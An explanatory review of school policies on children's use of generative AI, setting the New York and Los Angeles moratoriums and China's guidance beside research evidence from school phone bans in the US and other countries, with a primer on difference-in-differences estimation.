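# Restricting Children's Access to AI or Teaching Safe Use: What the Evidence Shows

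## The policies being compared and how their effects are estimated

Schools and governments have three broad ways of handling children's use of generative AI, software that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request. They can keep children from using it, give them a limited version, or teach them to use it well. On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States each announced policies for the new school year that rely heavily on the first approach.

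New York City's policy is the more elaborate. The NYC Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, meaning AI that pupils operate themselves, from the classes for two-year-olds up to 8th grade (age 13 or 14) (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system's enrolment. Pupils with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and the city also makes exceptions for pupils still learning English and for career courses such as computer science. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are banned in every grade. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but New York City Public Schools does not let them use it for grading or decisions about pupils.

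The rules are slightly less restrictive for high schools. Every pupil in grades 9 to 12 must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, on privacy and bias, and on when its use is appropriate in school. Up to 50,000 of these pupils, in at most five classes per school, can also join one of five pilots supervised by a trained teacher. One pilot gives pupils 15 minutes a week with Quill, a tool for close reading and writing from evidence. Another gives them 20 minutes a week with Edia, which coaches them through maths problems step by step and may be used in class but never for homework. No pilot allows more than about one class period a week. In April 2027, a coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and officials will recommend what to do next.

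The Los Angeles rule is blunter. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) reports that the district now runs filtering software that stops an estimated 378,000 pupils from opening generative AI tools on its laptops and tablets. The announcement surprised members of the district's school board. The block also applies on a personal laptop while a pupil is signed in to a district profile. Before the block, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking a digital citizenship course and reviewing the district's responsible use policy, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive.

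Both cities had restricted AI before these moratoriums. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's chancellor, was ready to "embrace" it. In March 2026 the city proposed a traffic-light scheme that put almost all pupil use in the yellow band, where individual teachers would decide, but shelved the draft after a backlash. Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, and about half the candidates in Chicago's November 2026 school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*.

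The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) ties permission to the stage of schooling. Primary pupils should not use open-ended content generation on their own, though their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may examine the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent", and those in grades 10 to 12 may do exploratory projects that draw on how the technology works. The ministry asks local authorities to keep a whitelist of tools and warns schools against "one-size-fits-all" management. It is more relaxed than New York about emotional uses, allowing pupils to confide in an AI assistant about study anxiety if teachers and parents supervise.

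### Restriction, scaffolded access and teaching

A restriction is a rule or technical block meant to stop children below a certain age from using a product, a feature, or a device in a certain place. Scaffolded access is permitted use with built-in limits, such as supervision, a time cap, or a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. AI literacy teaching consists of lessons on how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Schools can offer these lessons with or without access to the tools.

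New York uses all of these policies, but for different groups of children. Ten-year-olds there are under a restriction. 16-year-olds in the Edia pilot get scaffolded access and a longer literacy course that comes with the pilots. Most other 16-year-olds get the two lessons and no AI tool to practise on. If 600,000 pupils are two-thirds of enrolment, the remaining third, roughly 300,000, are in high school, and at least five in six of them will be outside the pilots. Los Angeles combined teaching with scaffolded access until September, then replaced that combination with a restriction. In China the mix of policies changes as children get older.

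Anyone studying New York's results will have to separate the effect of the AI moratorium from that of the screen-time rules the city announced with it. The city ended individual screen time up to 2nd grade and recommended daily caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If ten-year-olds read better next spring, either policy or both could be the reason.

### How many children use AI, and on whose devices

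The fullest recent count for the United States is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% use some form of AI and 24% use it every day. The 86% figure is a bit high because it includes the AI-written summaries above search results, which a child can hardly avoid. Chatbot use is a better guide. The survey found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, nearly all of whom would fall under a rule like New York's. Among children who use AI, 89% do so for fun, 85% for schoolwork, 75% to make things such as images or stories, and 37% to talk about feelings or personal problems.

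Estimates of schoolwork use vary with the question. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with it. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) summarises a survey of 3,000 secondary pupils by the nonprofit Britebound, in which 67% used AI for school, most commonly to find answers to homework problems. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), based on 1,017 teenagers in April and May 2026, found that 70% did. Of those users, 63% get answers from the AI in some form and 25% use an answer exactly as it comes, but 77% also use it in ways that leave them to work out the answers themselves, such as checking finished work. Most (68%) rely on general-purpose tools like ChatGPT, which will do the whole assignment on request. Only 14% use a tutor such as Khanmigo. So children now mostly use open chatbots, which are very different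 from the tools in New York's pilots.

None of these surveys shows how much of children's AI use happens at school and how much at home. The closest evidence is from the March survey, which asked about devices. Among children who use AI, 78% do so on their own device, 44% on a school computer or tablet, and 26% on a shared family device. For ages 9 to 12, the figures are 64%, 47% and 37%. Because the groups overlap, it is unclear how many children would lose access to AI altogether if school devices blocked it. Such a block should affect the youngest users most. At 16 or 17, 94% use AI on their own device, which the block would not affect.

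Children's exposure to AI at home also depends on their parents. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026), based on a RAND survey of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, reports that these parents contribute to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork by using it more themselves and encouraging their teenagers to use it more. Common Sense Media found similar rates of use across income levels, but it counted any use of any AI, including search summaries, so both findings can be true.

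It is hard to tell how much schools already teach about AI, because survey results differ widely. In the spring survey of teenagers, 26% said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate. In the March survey, 51% said "their school or a teacher" had told them about this. Nearly eight in ten educators told the EdWeek Research Center that high school pupils in their district get lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. Differences in the wording of the questions and the ages covered must explain some of this variation, and pupils probably also don't remember some of the lessons their schools provide.

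### Estimating what a policy does

Children's use of AI is also rising fast, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons an unreliable way to judge a policy. According to K-12 Dive, RAND found that the share of middle school pupils using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025. A district that blocked AI that summer and surveyed its pupils in December could easily have found more use than before and concluded that the block had backfired.

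The usual solution is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Suppose a district called Ashby blocks AI in September, its neighbour Barton does nothing, and both give the same test every spring.

| | Spring before | Spring after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (blocks AI) | 250 | 256 | +6 |
| Barton (no block) | 260 | 263 | +3 |

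Difference-in-differences estimates the block's effect by subtracting Barton's change from Ashby's, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 points. Barton's gain stands in for the gain Ashby would have made without the block, perhaps because that year's test was a little easier. Comparing the two districts only after the block would make the policy look harmful, because Ashby was 7 points behind, while looking at Ashby alone would credit the policy with the full 6 points.

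The estimate assumes that Ashby would also have gained 3 points without the block. Researchers can't observe this, but they can look at earlier years. If Ashby was already gaining 2 points a year on Barton before the block, most of the 3-point "effect" is the old trend continuing. Even if the two districts had moved in step for years, something else that changed in Ashby that same September, such as a new maths curriculum or a cap on screen time, could also have affected scores. When many places adopt a policy in different years, a careless analysis will also compare late adopters with early ones, whose scores may still be changing because of their own policy. Newer versions of the method avoid this.

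Two districts are also far too few, because scores drift a few points by chance. Real studies therefore use many schools or regions and report a confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the estimate is 3 points and the interval runs from −1 to 7, the policy could be helpful, useless, or slightly harmful.

A randomised trial avoids having to guess what would have happened otherwise. Researchers draw lots to decide who gets the tutor or the lessons, and with enough participants the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. In schools they usually draw lots between whole classes or schools, since pupils in one room share a teacher and show each other things. However, assigning 1,000 pupils in 40 classes gives much less information than assigning them individually. The result also depends on what the comparison group gets, because a tutor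 may work better than no help but worse than an ordinary worksheet with a teacher nearby. Trials suit tools and lessons, which researchers can give to some classes and not others. A national law that starts on one date is much harder to randomise, so much of the evidence on phones and age limits comes from difference-in-differences and related methods.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers convert them to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. Say the SD of the Ashby test is 40 points. A 3-point gain is then 3/40, or about 0.08 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile. A gain of a full SD would move the same pupil to the 84th. The same 3-point gain would be 0.12 SD in a selective school where scores are closer together and the SD is 25 points, even though pupils there had learned no more.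 A gain of 0.1 SD on a well-being questionnaire also can't be compared in size with a gain of 0.1 SD in maths, because the two measure different things.

The difference between the effect of a rule and the effect of stopping use matters most for restrictions. Ashby's 3 points are the effect of having the rule, averaged over all pupils, including those who never used AI and those who kept using it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating the effect on pupils who stopped also requires knowing how much the rule reduced use. If the share of Ashby's pupils using AI for homework fell by 20 percentage points relative to Barton, and the block helped only the pupils who stopped, then those pupils gained an average of 3/0.20 = 15 points, or nearly 0.4 SD. The second assumption is a strong one, and it fails if Ashby's teachers respond to the block by rewriting homework for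 everybody. The estimate also depends on substitution, meaning what children do instead when a product is taken away. If the pupils who gave up ChatGPT started copying from an older sister, the 15 points measure the effect of switching from one to the other.

The same arithmetic shows that a disappointing result can reveal little about the effect of stopping AI use. Suppose use in Ashby falls by only 5 percentage points and scores stay flat, with a confidence interval from −2 to +2 points. A school board can fairly conclude that the rule had almost no effect on its average pupil's score. But dividing by 0.05 to get the effect per pupil who stopped gives an interval from −40 to +40 points, or one SD in either direction. A mother still can't tell from this result whether her son would learn more without AI.

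Little is known yet about how much restrictions in schools reduce AI use. The nearest evidence is Common Sense Media's spring survey, in which 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had gone to a personal device instead. Blocks may fail a good deal less often than this, because the question went only to teenagers who use AI for schoolwork and so missed anyone whom a block had put off entirely. Pupils who comply fully can still encounter AI, because Google's search engine now summarises results with generative AI by default, as Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Los Angeles has told pupils not to interact with these summaries, but they still appear at the top of the page.

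## School phone restrictions in the United States: phone use, discipline, well-being and test scores

Unlike with AI, researchers know roughly how much school restrictions reduce phone use, and they have tracked behaviour, well-being and test scores afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from two American studies, one of schools across the country that had pupils lock their phones in pouches, and one of a Florida district that told pupils to keep their phones silenced in their bags all day. In both, phone use fell sharply, suspensions rose in the first year, and average test scores changed by about one percentile point or less.

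### Lockable pouches across the country

Yondr makes fabric phone pouches that lock with a magnet. Students put their phones in the pouches when they arrive and carry them until a magnetic base at the school unlocks them at the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied middle and high schools that adopted the pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years. To estimate the effect on test scores, they compared 1,777 of these schools with about 43,000 that had not adopted the pouches.

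Schools that bought pouches were more often urban than other schools (58% against 27%), their pupils were twice as likely to be Black, and their average test scores were lower by half a standard deviation of school averages. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters in size, location, ethnic mix, neighbourhood income and a few other respects. With these weights, the two groups had nearly the same test scores before adoption, which is reassuring because the researchers had not used scores to set the weights.

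They then used a newer version of difference-in-differences, which compared each year's adopters only with schools that had no pouches. Before adoption, the two groups' trends looked similar for most outcomes but differed slightly for pupils' attention in class.

The team also pre-registered the study, publishing their choice of outcomes, subgroups and methods before estimating any effects. This mattered most for the pupil surveys, which came from Panorama Education, a company that runs questionnaires for schools. The data included 234 different questions, and anyone choosing among them afterwards could find one that had improved by chance. The team chose well-being in advance because much of the public debate is about it. They then asked 152 teachers and administrators which other answers a phone ban would be most likely to change, and chose attention in class and online bullying.

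The study relied on Yondr, which sells the phone pouches, for the list of schools that used them and the dates when they started. In a radio interview carried by WJCT (2026), Thomas Dee, a Stanford education professor and co-author of the study, called the arrangement a partnership. Yondr sent three versions of its records, and some schools in one version were missing from the next. The researchers excluded those schools and others whose dates they couldn't trust, 351 of 4,607 in all. If schools that had given up on the pouches were more likely to be missing, excluding them would make the pouches look more effective than they are. This probably doesn't matter much, because the results barely changed when the researchers also dropped schools whose accounts Yondr had marked as cancelled. Yondr was not among the study's funders, which were foundations, Stanford Impact Labs and the National Governors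 Association.

### What the pouches changed

Teachers at pouch schools estimated that the share of their pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% before the change to 13% afterwards, a drop of 48 percentage points. Many other schools also tightened their rules, usually in milder ways, and teachers outside the pouch schools reported an average drop of 25 points. The pouches therefore seem to have cut classroom use by about 23 points beyond the drop elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the teachers were recalling the earlier period, and the pouch schools in the survey were in somewhat better-off neighbourhoods than pouch schools in general.

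The other measure of phone use is location signals, or pings, which don't rely on anyone's memory. A phone sends a ping when an app requests its location, which happens mostly while someone is using the phone. Allcott and colleagues found that, compared with the other schools, pings from pouch schools during lessons fell by about 16% in the first year, 19% in the second and 30% in the third. Pupils' own use almost certainly fell by more than that, because pings also come from teachers' and visitors' phones and from some phones that are switched on inside pouches.

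Suspensions rose by about 16% in the year of adoption. Going by California's figures, this means that roughly 3.5% of pupils were suspended in a year instead of 3%. The estimate moved back towards zero the following year. Some of the rise may be punishment for phone use itself, and some may come from pupils bothering each other when they could no longer use their phones. The state records don't show how much each contributed.

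Pupils' well-being seemed to recover as well, but the evidence is thin. The measure combines questions about how often pupils had recently felt happy, safe, lonely or worried. It fell by about 0.2 SD in the year of adoption and was 0.16 SD above the comparison schools two years later. *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026), Stanford's own account of the study, presents this as a benefit that emerges with time. But the fall comes mainly from schools that adopted pouches in the year ending in 2025, which the researchers could observe for only one year. The rise comes from schools that adopted in the year ending in 2023, where well-being had hardly changed at first. Schools that adopted in the year ending in 2024 supplied no usable well-being data after adoption. So the researchers have not seen any group of schools decline and then recover,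 and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the passage of time from differences between early and late adopters. Well-being in the 2025 adopters may still improve. Averaged over all schools and years, the effect on well-being is about −0.1 SD, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Pupils did not report paying more attention in class, and their estimates of how likely someone from school was to bully them online did not change either. Yondr (2026) nonetheless listed "classroom focus" among the improvements in its press release about the study, perhaps based on the teachers' reports. Attendance, which averages 93%, did not improve, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 0.06 percentage points.

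On average, test scores did not change. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SDs) of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores, so an effect looks about twice as large in their units. The table halves their estimates to put them in SDs of individual pupils' scores. The last column shows what each estimate would mean for a pupil in the middle of the distribution.

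| Schools and subject | Effect (SD) | 95% interval | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools, maths and English | −0.002 | −0.012 to 0.008 | −0.1 |
| High schools, maths | +0.024 | 0.006 to 0.042 | +0.9 |
| High schools, English | +0.006 | −0.016 to 0.027 | +0.2 |
| Middle schools, maths | −0.014 | −0.027 to 0.000 | −0.5 |
| Middle schools, English | −0.009 | −0.021 to 0.004 | −0.3 |

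The only clear improvement is in high school maths, and it is small. A teacher one standard deviation above average at raising scores improves them by about five times as much. The middle school losses are even smaller, but they appear in nearly every version of the analysis.

### A Florida district where every school had the ban

Florida's 2023 law barred phones during lessons. One urban district, among the ten largest in the United States, went further and told pupils to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day, including at lunch. After a grace period ended on 4 September 2023, staff could send pupils who broke the rule for punishments as severe as suspension. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) used the district's records for the year before the ban and the two years after it. They don't name the district.

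Since the ban covered every school, there was no unaffected group to compare with. Figlio and Özek instead compared how outcomes changed in the third of schools with the heaviest pupil phone use before the ban and the third with the lightest. To estimate that use, they counted phone pings between 9am and 1pm on school days in the two months before the ban, and subtracted the pings on days when only teachers were at work. The remaining pings should mostly be from pupils.

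If a ban raises scores by 2 points in heavy-use schools and 1 point in light-use schools, comparing the two groups will show a gain of only 1 point. Figlio and Özek therefore describe their estimates as a lower bound, but this holds only if the ban also helped light-use schools. If those schools had little phone use to stop and enforcing the rule took up teachers' time, their scores might have fallen by 1 point. The comparison would then show a gain of 3 points when heavy-use schools had gained only 2. The small losses in the national study's middle schools suggest that this could happen in practice.

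The two groups of schools also differed before the ban. In the heavy-use group, two-thirds of pupils were in middle or high school, compared with half in the light-use group, and pupils got into disciplinary trouble more often (13% compared with 8% in a year). Figlio and Özek get similar results when they rank schools only against others serving the same ages, which reduces the concern about age differences. But they had only one year of pre-ban data, with three rounds of tests, to check that the groups had been following similar trends.

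Besides the phone ban, the law required districts to block social media on their own internet connections and required lessons for grades 6 to 12 on the effects of social media. Florida therefore combined restriction with teaching, the two approaches considered for AI, and the study can't separate their effects.

Pupils' phone activity fell to about a third of its previous level in the first two months. NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* (2025), which summarizes the paper, reports the same drop. This looks much larger than the fall in the national study, partly because Figlio and Özek subtracted the teachers' phones before calculating the percentage and compared the months before and after the ban without a comparison group. Phone activity elsewhere in the county did not change, so the ban is still the most likely cause.

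#### Who was disciplined

In the first month of enforcement, the district's suspension rate was about 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Based on the comparison of heavy-use and light-use schools, the ban's estimated effect over the first year was a 12% rise in suspensions. In-school suspensions, where a pupil stays in the building but out of class, rose by nearly 20%.

Most of the increase was among Black pupils, whose in-school suspensions rose by 48 per 10,000 pupils a month, about 30% above the rate in the comparison schools. The estimated increases for white and Hispanic pupils were 5 and 11, neither distinguishable from zero. Boys' in-school suspensions rose by about 20%, while the estimate for girls was not distinguishable from zero. The study doesn't establish whether Black pupils broke the phone rule more often or whether staff punished them more often for breaking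 it. A district planning a similar ban could find out by recording warnings and confiscations as well as suspensions.

By the second year, the overall effect on suspensions had disappeared. The suspension data are better evidence of recovery than the national well-being figures because they follow the same schools through both years. But the results differed by age. In elementary schools, disciplinary incidents in the second year were about half what they would have been without the ban. In middle and high schools, out-of-school suspensions, the most serious punishment in the data, remained elevated, at 18 extra per 10,000 pupils a month compared with 17 the year before.

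#### Scores and attendance

Test scores hardly changed in the first year of the ban. In the second, pupils in heavy-use schools gained 0.6 percentile points relative to pupils in light-use schools. They gained 1.1 points on the spring tests, which affect pupils' promotion and schools' ratings. That is about 0.03 SD, the unit used in the other study. The spring gain was 1.4 points for boys and 1.3 for pupils in middle and high schools, but there was no clear gain for girls or younger children. The district's raw scores rose 2 to 3 points from the year before the ban, but that figure includes anything else that raised scores across the district.

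Unexcused absences also fell by about half a percentage point from a base of 7.5%, or a little under one school day per pupil per year. Figlio and Özek calculate that this could account for nearly half of the test score gain in middle and high schools. The calculation is exploratory, and a school where pupils skip fewer days has probably changed in other ways. Oddly, total absences did not fall. Either some unexcused days became excused ones or suspensions, so pupils spent no more time in class, or the estimate for total absences is too imprecise to show the fall. The lack of change in total absences makes the Florida results easier to reconcile with the pouch study, which measured total attendance and found no improvement.

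The two studies' test score results are more similar than the headlines suggest. The pouch study's confidence interval includes average gains of up to about 0.3 percentile points, and the interval for Florida's second-year estimate runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.2, so a true effect of 0.2 percentile points would fit both. Researchers on both teams stressed to The Hechinger Report how similar their findings were.

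### Why a large drop in phone use barely raised scores

Phone use may have fallen less than it seems. In the National Education Policy Center's *The Digital Delusion*, Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who wants phones out of schools altogether, points out that average pings at pouch schools fell by only about 17% and that pupils still carry their phones in the pouches. He argues that craving for the phone continues to disrupt learning, so the study did not test a real ban.

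He is right about the average fall in pings, but he treats pings as a direct measure of pupils' phone use, which they aren't. To see how much their conclusion depends on the true fall in use, Allcott and colleagues divided the largest test score gain their data allow, 0.008 SD, by possible values for that fall. If the pouches cut phone use by 80%, as the teachers' reports suggest, ending it altogether would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD. If they cut it by only 20%, the maximum is 0.04 SD, or about 1.5 percentile points. That would be a real gain, but far smaller than the laws' supporters hoped for. This calculation assumes that halving phone use brings half the benefit of ending it. If Horvath is right that most of the benefit comes only once the phone is gone, the maximum could be higher. Neither study can show whether it is, because neither looked at schools where pupils left their phones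 at home.

Phone use may also have fallen less than it seems, because the teachers estimated how many pupils used their phones, not for how long. A pupil who glanced at one message counts the same as one who watched videos all lesson, so a fall from 61% to 13% could free up a lot of learning time or very little.

Many comparison schools already had phone rules, which could have made an effect harder to detect, but this explains little of the result. When Allcott and colleagues used only comparison schools whose teachers reported no change of policy in five years, the average effect stayed at zero, and the largest gain consistent with the data was still under 0.02 SD. Among the pouch schools in the teacher survey, 62% had previously let pupils carry phones as long as they kept them out of sight, and 23% had had no formal policy. The result therefore describes a move from weak rules to a strict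 one, and is a less certain guide for schools where pupils use phones freely.

Dee thinks schools need more time. He calls the early results "sobering" but says it would be a mistake to move on from phone bans (Klein, 2026, *Do Student Cellphone Bans Improve Academic Achievement?*). He also notes that the most recent adopters saw slight gains in scores, and suggests that bans may be working better as more people come to see them as worthwhile. Florida's gains did arrive in the second year. However, the pouch schools that Allcott and colleagues followed longest, the 2023 adopters, have had three years to adjust, and their scores fell by about 0.025 SD. The 2025 adopters gained about 0.015 SD in their only year of data. If schools only needed more time, the 2023 adopters should be ahead. Growing public support fits the pattern better, but so would almost any difference between early and late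 adopters.

Pupils may also have switched from phones to other devices. David Figlio told The Hechinger Report that they often move to texting, games or social media on the laptops and tablets that schools still allow. Such substitution would explain why pupils at pouch schools did not report paying more attention. It would also fit a randomised trial in India, where taking phones away from university students who had few laptops in class produced some of the largest gains in any phone study. Florida, where scores rose, also blocked social media on school networks, which limits this kind of substitution. But neither American study measured what pupils did on their laptops, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. It would be easy to check, because many schools already log the sites that their devices visit.

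Pupils may instead have distracted each other. Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger pupils, who have less self-control, may be more likely to replace phones with other disruption, which could be why middle schools did worse than high schools. Phone activity also fell less in middle schools, so they may have taken on the burden of enforcing the rule for a smaller benefit. The discipline records only weakly support the distraction explanation. Disciplinary incidents rose at least as much in high schools, where maths scores improved, as in middle schools, where scores fell. By the third year the extra suspensions had gone, but average scores had still not risen. Milder distractions such as whispering and note-passing could still have played a part, since they don't lead to suspensions.

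Figlio offers another explanation, that phones may do much of their harm outside school. A ban that lasts seven hours a day will not stop pupils from staying up late on their phones or cutting corners on homework. Phones could then be a major cause of falling achievement even though school bans hardly raise it. Neither study has data on sleep or homework, so neither can test this explanation.

The results are hard to reconcile with what people in schools say. In an EdWeek Research Center survey of nearly 600 teachers, principals and district leaders that Klein describes, about two-thirds said that phone restrictions had helped learning, behaviour, mental health and engagement. At pouch schools, teachers' satisfaction with the phone policy rose from 26% to 75%. Some of the changes they notice may be real but not measured by state tests in maths and English. Matthew Gentzkow, a Stanford economist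 who also worked on the pouch study, told Zaske that there may be learning that test scores don't measure, and that pupils may be talking and playing more at lunch. Teachers are also good judges of how their own working day has changed, and lessons are easier to teach when they no longer have to police Snapchat, even if test scores don't rise.

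## School phone restrictions in other countries and why the results differ

The two American studies found that strict phone rules changed average test scores by about one percentile point or less. In other countries, some researchers have found gains two to four times as large, and others have found none. The studies differ greatly in setting and method, and one important difference is who decided on the restriction.

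### Schools that chose their own rules

England had no national policy on phones in the 2000s, so each school wrote its own. Beland and Murphy (*Ill Communication*, 2015) asked secondary schools in Birmingham, Leicester, London and Manchester when their rules had changed, and linked the answers to pupils' exam records from 2001 to 2011. They counted a school as having a ban if it kept phones off the premises or collected them at the start of the day. They used difference-in-differences to compare results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, allowing for each pupil's scores at 11.

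GCSE results rose by 0.064 SD after a phone ban, or by about 0.07 SD in the journal version of the study (Beland and Murphy, 2016). Pupils whose scores at age 11 were in the lowest fifth gained 0.14 SD and those in the next fifth gained 0.10 SD, while results for the top fifth did not change.

Only 91 schools answered the survey, 21% of those asked, and their pupils made more progress than average over the whole period. Beland and Murphy checked whether these schools were already improving by pretending that each ban had started two years early, and found no gain. That check can't rule out gains caused by a new headteacher who banned phones and tightened up everything else at the same time. The researchers also adjusted for other changes of policy or leadership, but relied mostly on headteachers to remember them.

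Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) studied Swedish lower secondary schools with much the same method as the English study, *Ill Communication*, using data from 1997 to the late 2010s. They found no effect on results in 9th grade, when pupils are 15 or 16, and could rule out even small gains. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists their study as a failed replication of *Ill Communication*. But they had only school averages, so they couldn't check whether low achievers had gained. If the lowest fifth had gained 0.14 SD, as in England, and nobody else had gained, the average would have risen by only 0.03 SD.

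Norwegian schools also set their own rules. In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, Abrahamsson (2024) surveyed middle schools, which teach pupils from about 13 to 16, and linked 477 of them to national records on grades and health care. Girls who had a ban throughout middle school finished with a grade average 0.08 SD higher than girls who had none. They also scored 0.22 SD higher in externally marked maths exams and were 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose an academic track afterwards. Boys did not benefit, and the overall effect on grades was zero, as in Sweden.

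There are several reasons to be cautious about the girls' results. Their English and Norwegian exam scores did not improve, and the gain in their grade average falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference between girls and boys could also be due to chance. Every school in the sample eventually restricted phones, so Abrahamsson had to compare early adopters with late ones. Newer difference-in-differences methods handle such comparisons properly, but they need schools that have not yet restricted phones, and she judged that she had too few years of data to use late adopters that way.

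### Bans that schools did not choose

When a government bans phones in every school at once, the timing doesn't depend on one headteacher's efforts to improve a school. Two regional governments in Spain banned phones in schools from 2015. In *Banning mobile phones in schools*, Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella compared bullying and scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between these regions and others. They used synthetic control, which compares each region with a ban to a weighted mix of regions without one that resembled it beforehand. The average gain in scores was about 0.10 standard deviations, according to a later summary by Lichand and colleagues, who studied a ban in Brazil. But Abrahamsson points out that scores rose in only one of the two regions, and a single region could have improved for many other reasons.

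Rio de Janeiro provides a better test because it has hundreds of schools. In August 2023 the city banned phones in lessons unless a teacher wanted pupils to use them, and in February 2024 it extended the ban to the whole school day. Some schools already had a rule this strict. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, 2026) compared pupils in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) at those schools with pupils at schools that had previously had looser rules or none. Its main results come from 154 schools, paired so that the two groups had similar pupils, facilities and locations.

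Test scores in the two groups had followed parallel trends for the six quarters before the ban. Once the ban covered the whole school day, scores in the previously lax schools, which had started lower, rose by 0.06 SD relative to the strict ones, and this relative gain was still growing at the end of 2024. Low achievers gained most. The classroom-only phase had produced no clear gain, but it lasted just two quarters, too short to show whether banning phones at break matters.

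Two other changes in Rio could have affected the comparison. Tests became harder in 2024, and the city hired extra teachers for underserved schools. The previously lax schools had poorer pupils, so they may have received more of those teachers. The result hardly changed after adjusting for each school's earlier scores and pupil–teacher ratio.

The total effect of the ban could be larger than 0.06 SD, because phone use also fell in the schools that were already strict. In a 2025 survey, 40% of principals at strict schools recalled that most or all pupils had used phones in class before the ban, and 15% said this was still true. At previously lax schools the share fell from 52% to 19%.

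Lichand and colleagues tried to account for the gain that strict schools also made. In the paired schools, the share reporting heavy use fell by about 24 percentage points where rules were already strict and 34 where they had been lax. They reasoned that if the extra 10 points produced a gain of 0.06 SD, then 34 points should have produced about 0.20 SD. By the same reasoning, a school that went from heavy phone use to light use would gain 0.6 SD, three times what a well-known American experiment achieved by cutting class sizes in the early grades. That is hard to believe, and the estimate is probably too high because the measure of phone use misses pupils who still use a phone but for less time. Lichand and colleagues left the 0.20 SD estimate out of the abstract of a later version, and 0.06 SD is the safer figure.

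The Indian trial avoids these problems by assigning the rule at random. Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025) quotes the abstract by Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, whose trial covered nearly 17,000 students in higher education. Making students hand in their phones during class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations on average, with the largest gains for first-year students, lower performers and those outside science and technology. Students under the rule also became more supportive of it. This is good evidence that phones in class can reduce learning, but 12-year-olds may respond differently.

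### Restrictions that hardly changed phone use

In Chile, individual teachers mostly decided whether pupils could use phones. *The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms* (Shi and Villarroel, 2026) used data on about 360,000 pupils from 2017 to 2019. It compared classes taught by the same teacher in stricter and laxer years, and the same pupil's results in two subjects with different phone rules. Stricter rules had no effect on test scores, and the study ruled out gains larger than 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, depending on the comparison.

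The rules hardly changed phone use, either. About nine in ten teachers already allowed phones rarely or never, and the study compared these teachers with the few who allowed phones often. Under a stricter teacher, the share of 13-year-olds who said they used their phones for fun in class fell by 3 percentage points. The share did not fall measurably among 15-year-olds. If every pupil who stopped had gained half a standard deviation, a very large effect, the average would have risen by only 0.015 SD, too little for the study to detect. The true fall may have been larger, because the question covered all of a pupil's lessons, not only those with the stricter teacher. Even so, the study provides little evidence about what happens when pupils put their phones away.

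The same problem affects a study of English schools by Goodyear and colleagues (2025), which compared schools with strict and permissive phone rules at one point in time and found no differences in well-being or academic outcomes. As Shi and Villarroel note, pupils at the strict schools did not use phones or social media meaningfully less overall. Pupils who spent more time on their phones did have worse outcomes, but that could be because unhappy or struggling pupils use their phones more.

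The study is also like comparing Ashby with Barton only after the block. If schools with more bullying or weaker results are more likely to adopt strict rules, a successful ban might only bring them level with other schools.

### Bullying and mental health

Studies outside the United States have found more consistent gains on bullying than on test scores. In Norway, reported bullying fell by about 0.4 standard deviations for both girls and boys after three or four years of a ban. These are standard deviations of school averages, so the change for a typical pupil would be much smaller. Abrahamsson also cites Spanish estimates that bullying fell by 15–18% among pupils aged 12 to 14 and 9–18% among those aged 15 to 17.

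The American pouch study found no change in bullying, but it measured only how likely pupils thought they were to be bullied online. The Norwegian survey also covered name-calling, pushing and hitting, so both findings could be right. It would still be odd for a phone ban to reduce pushing but not online bullying.

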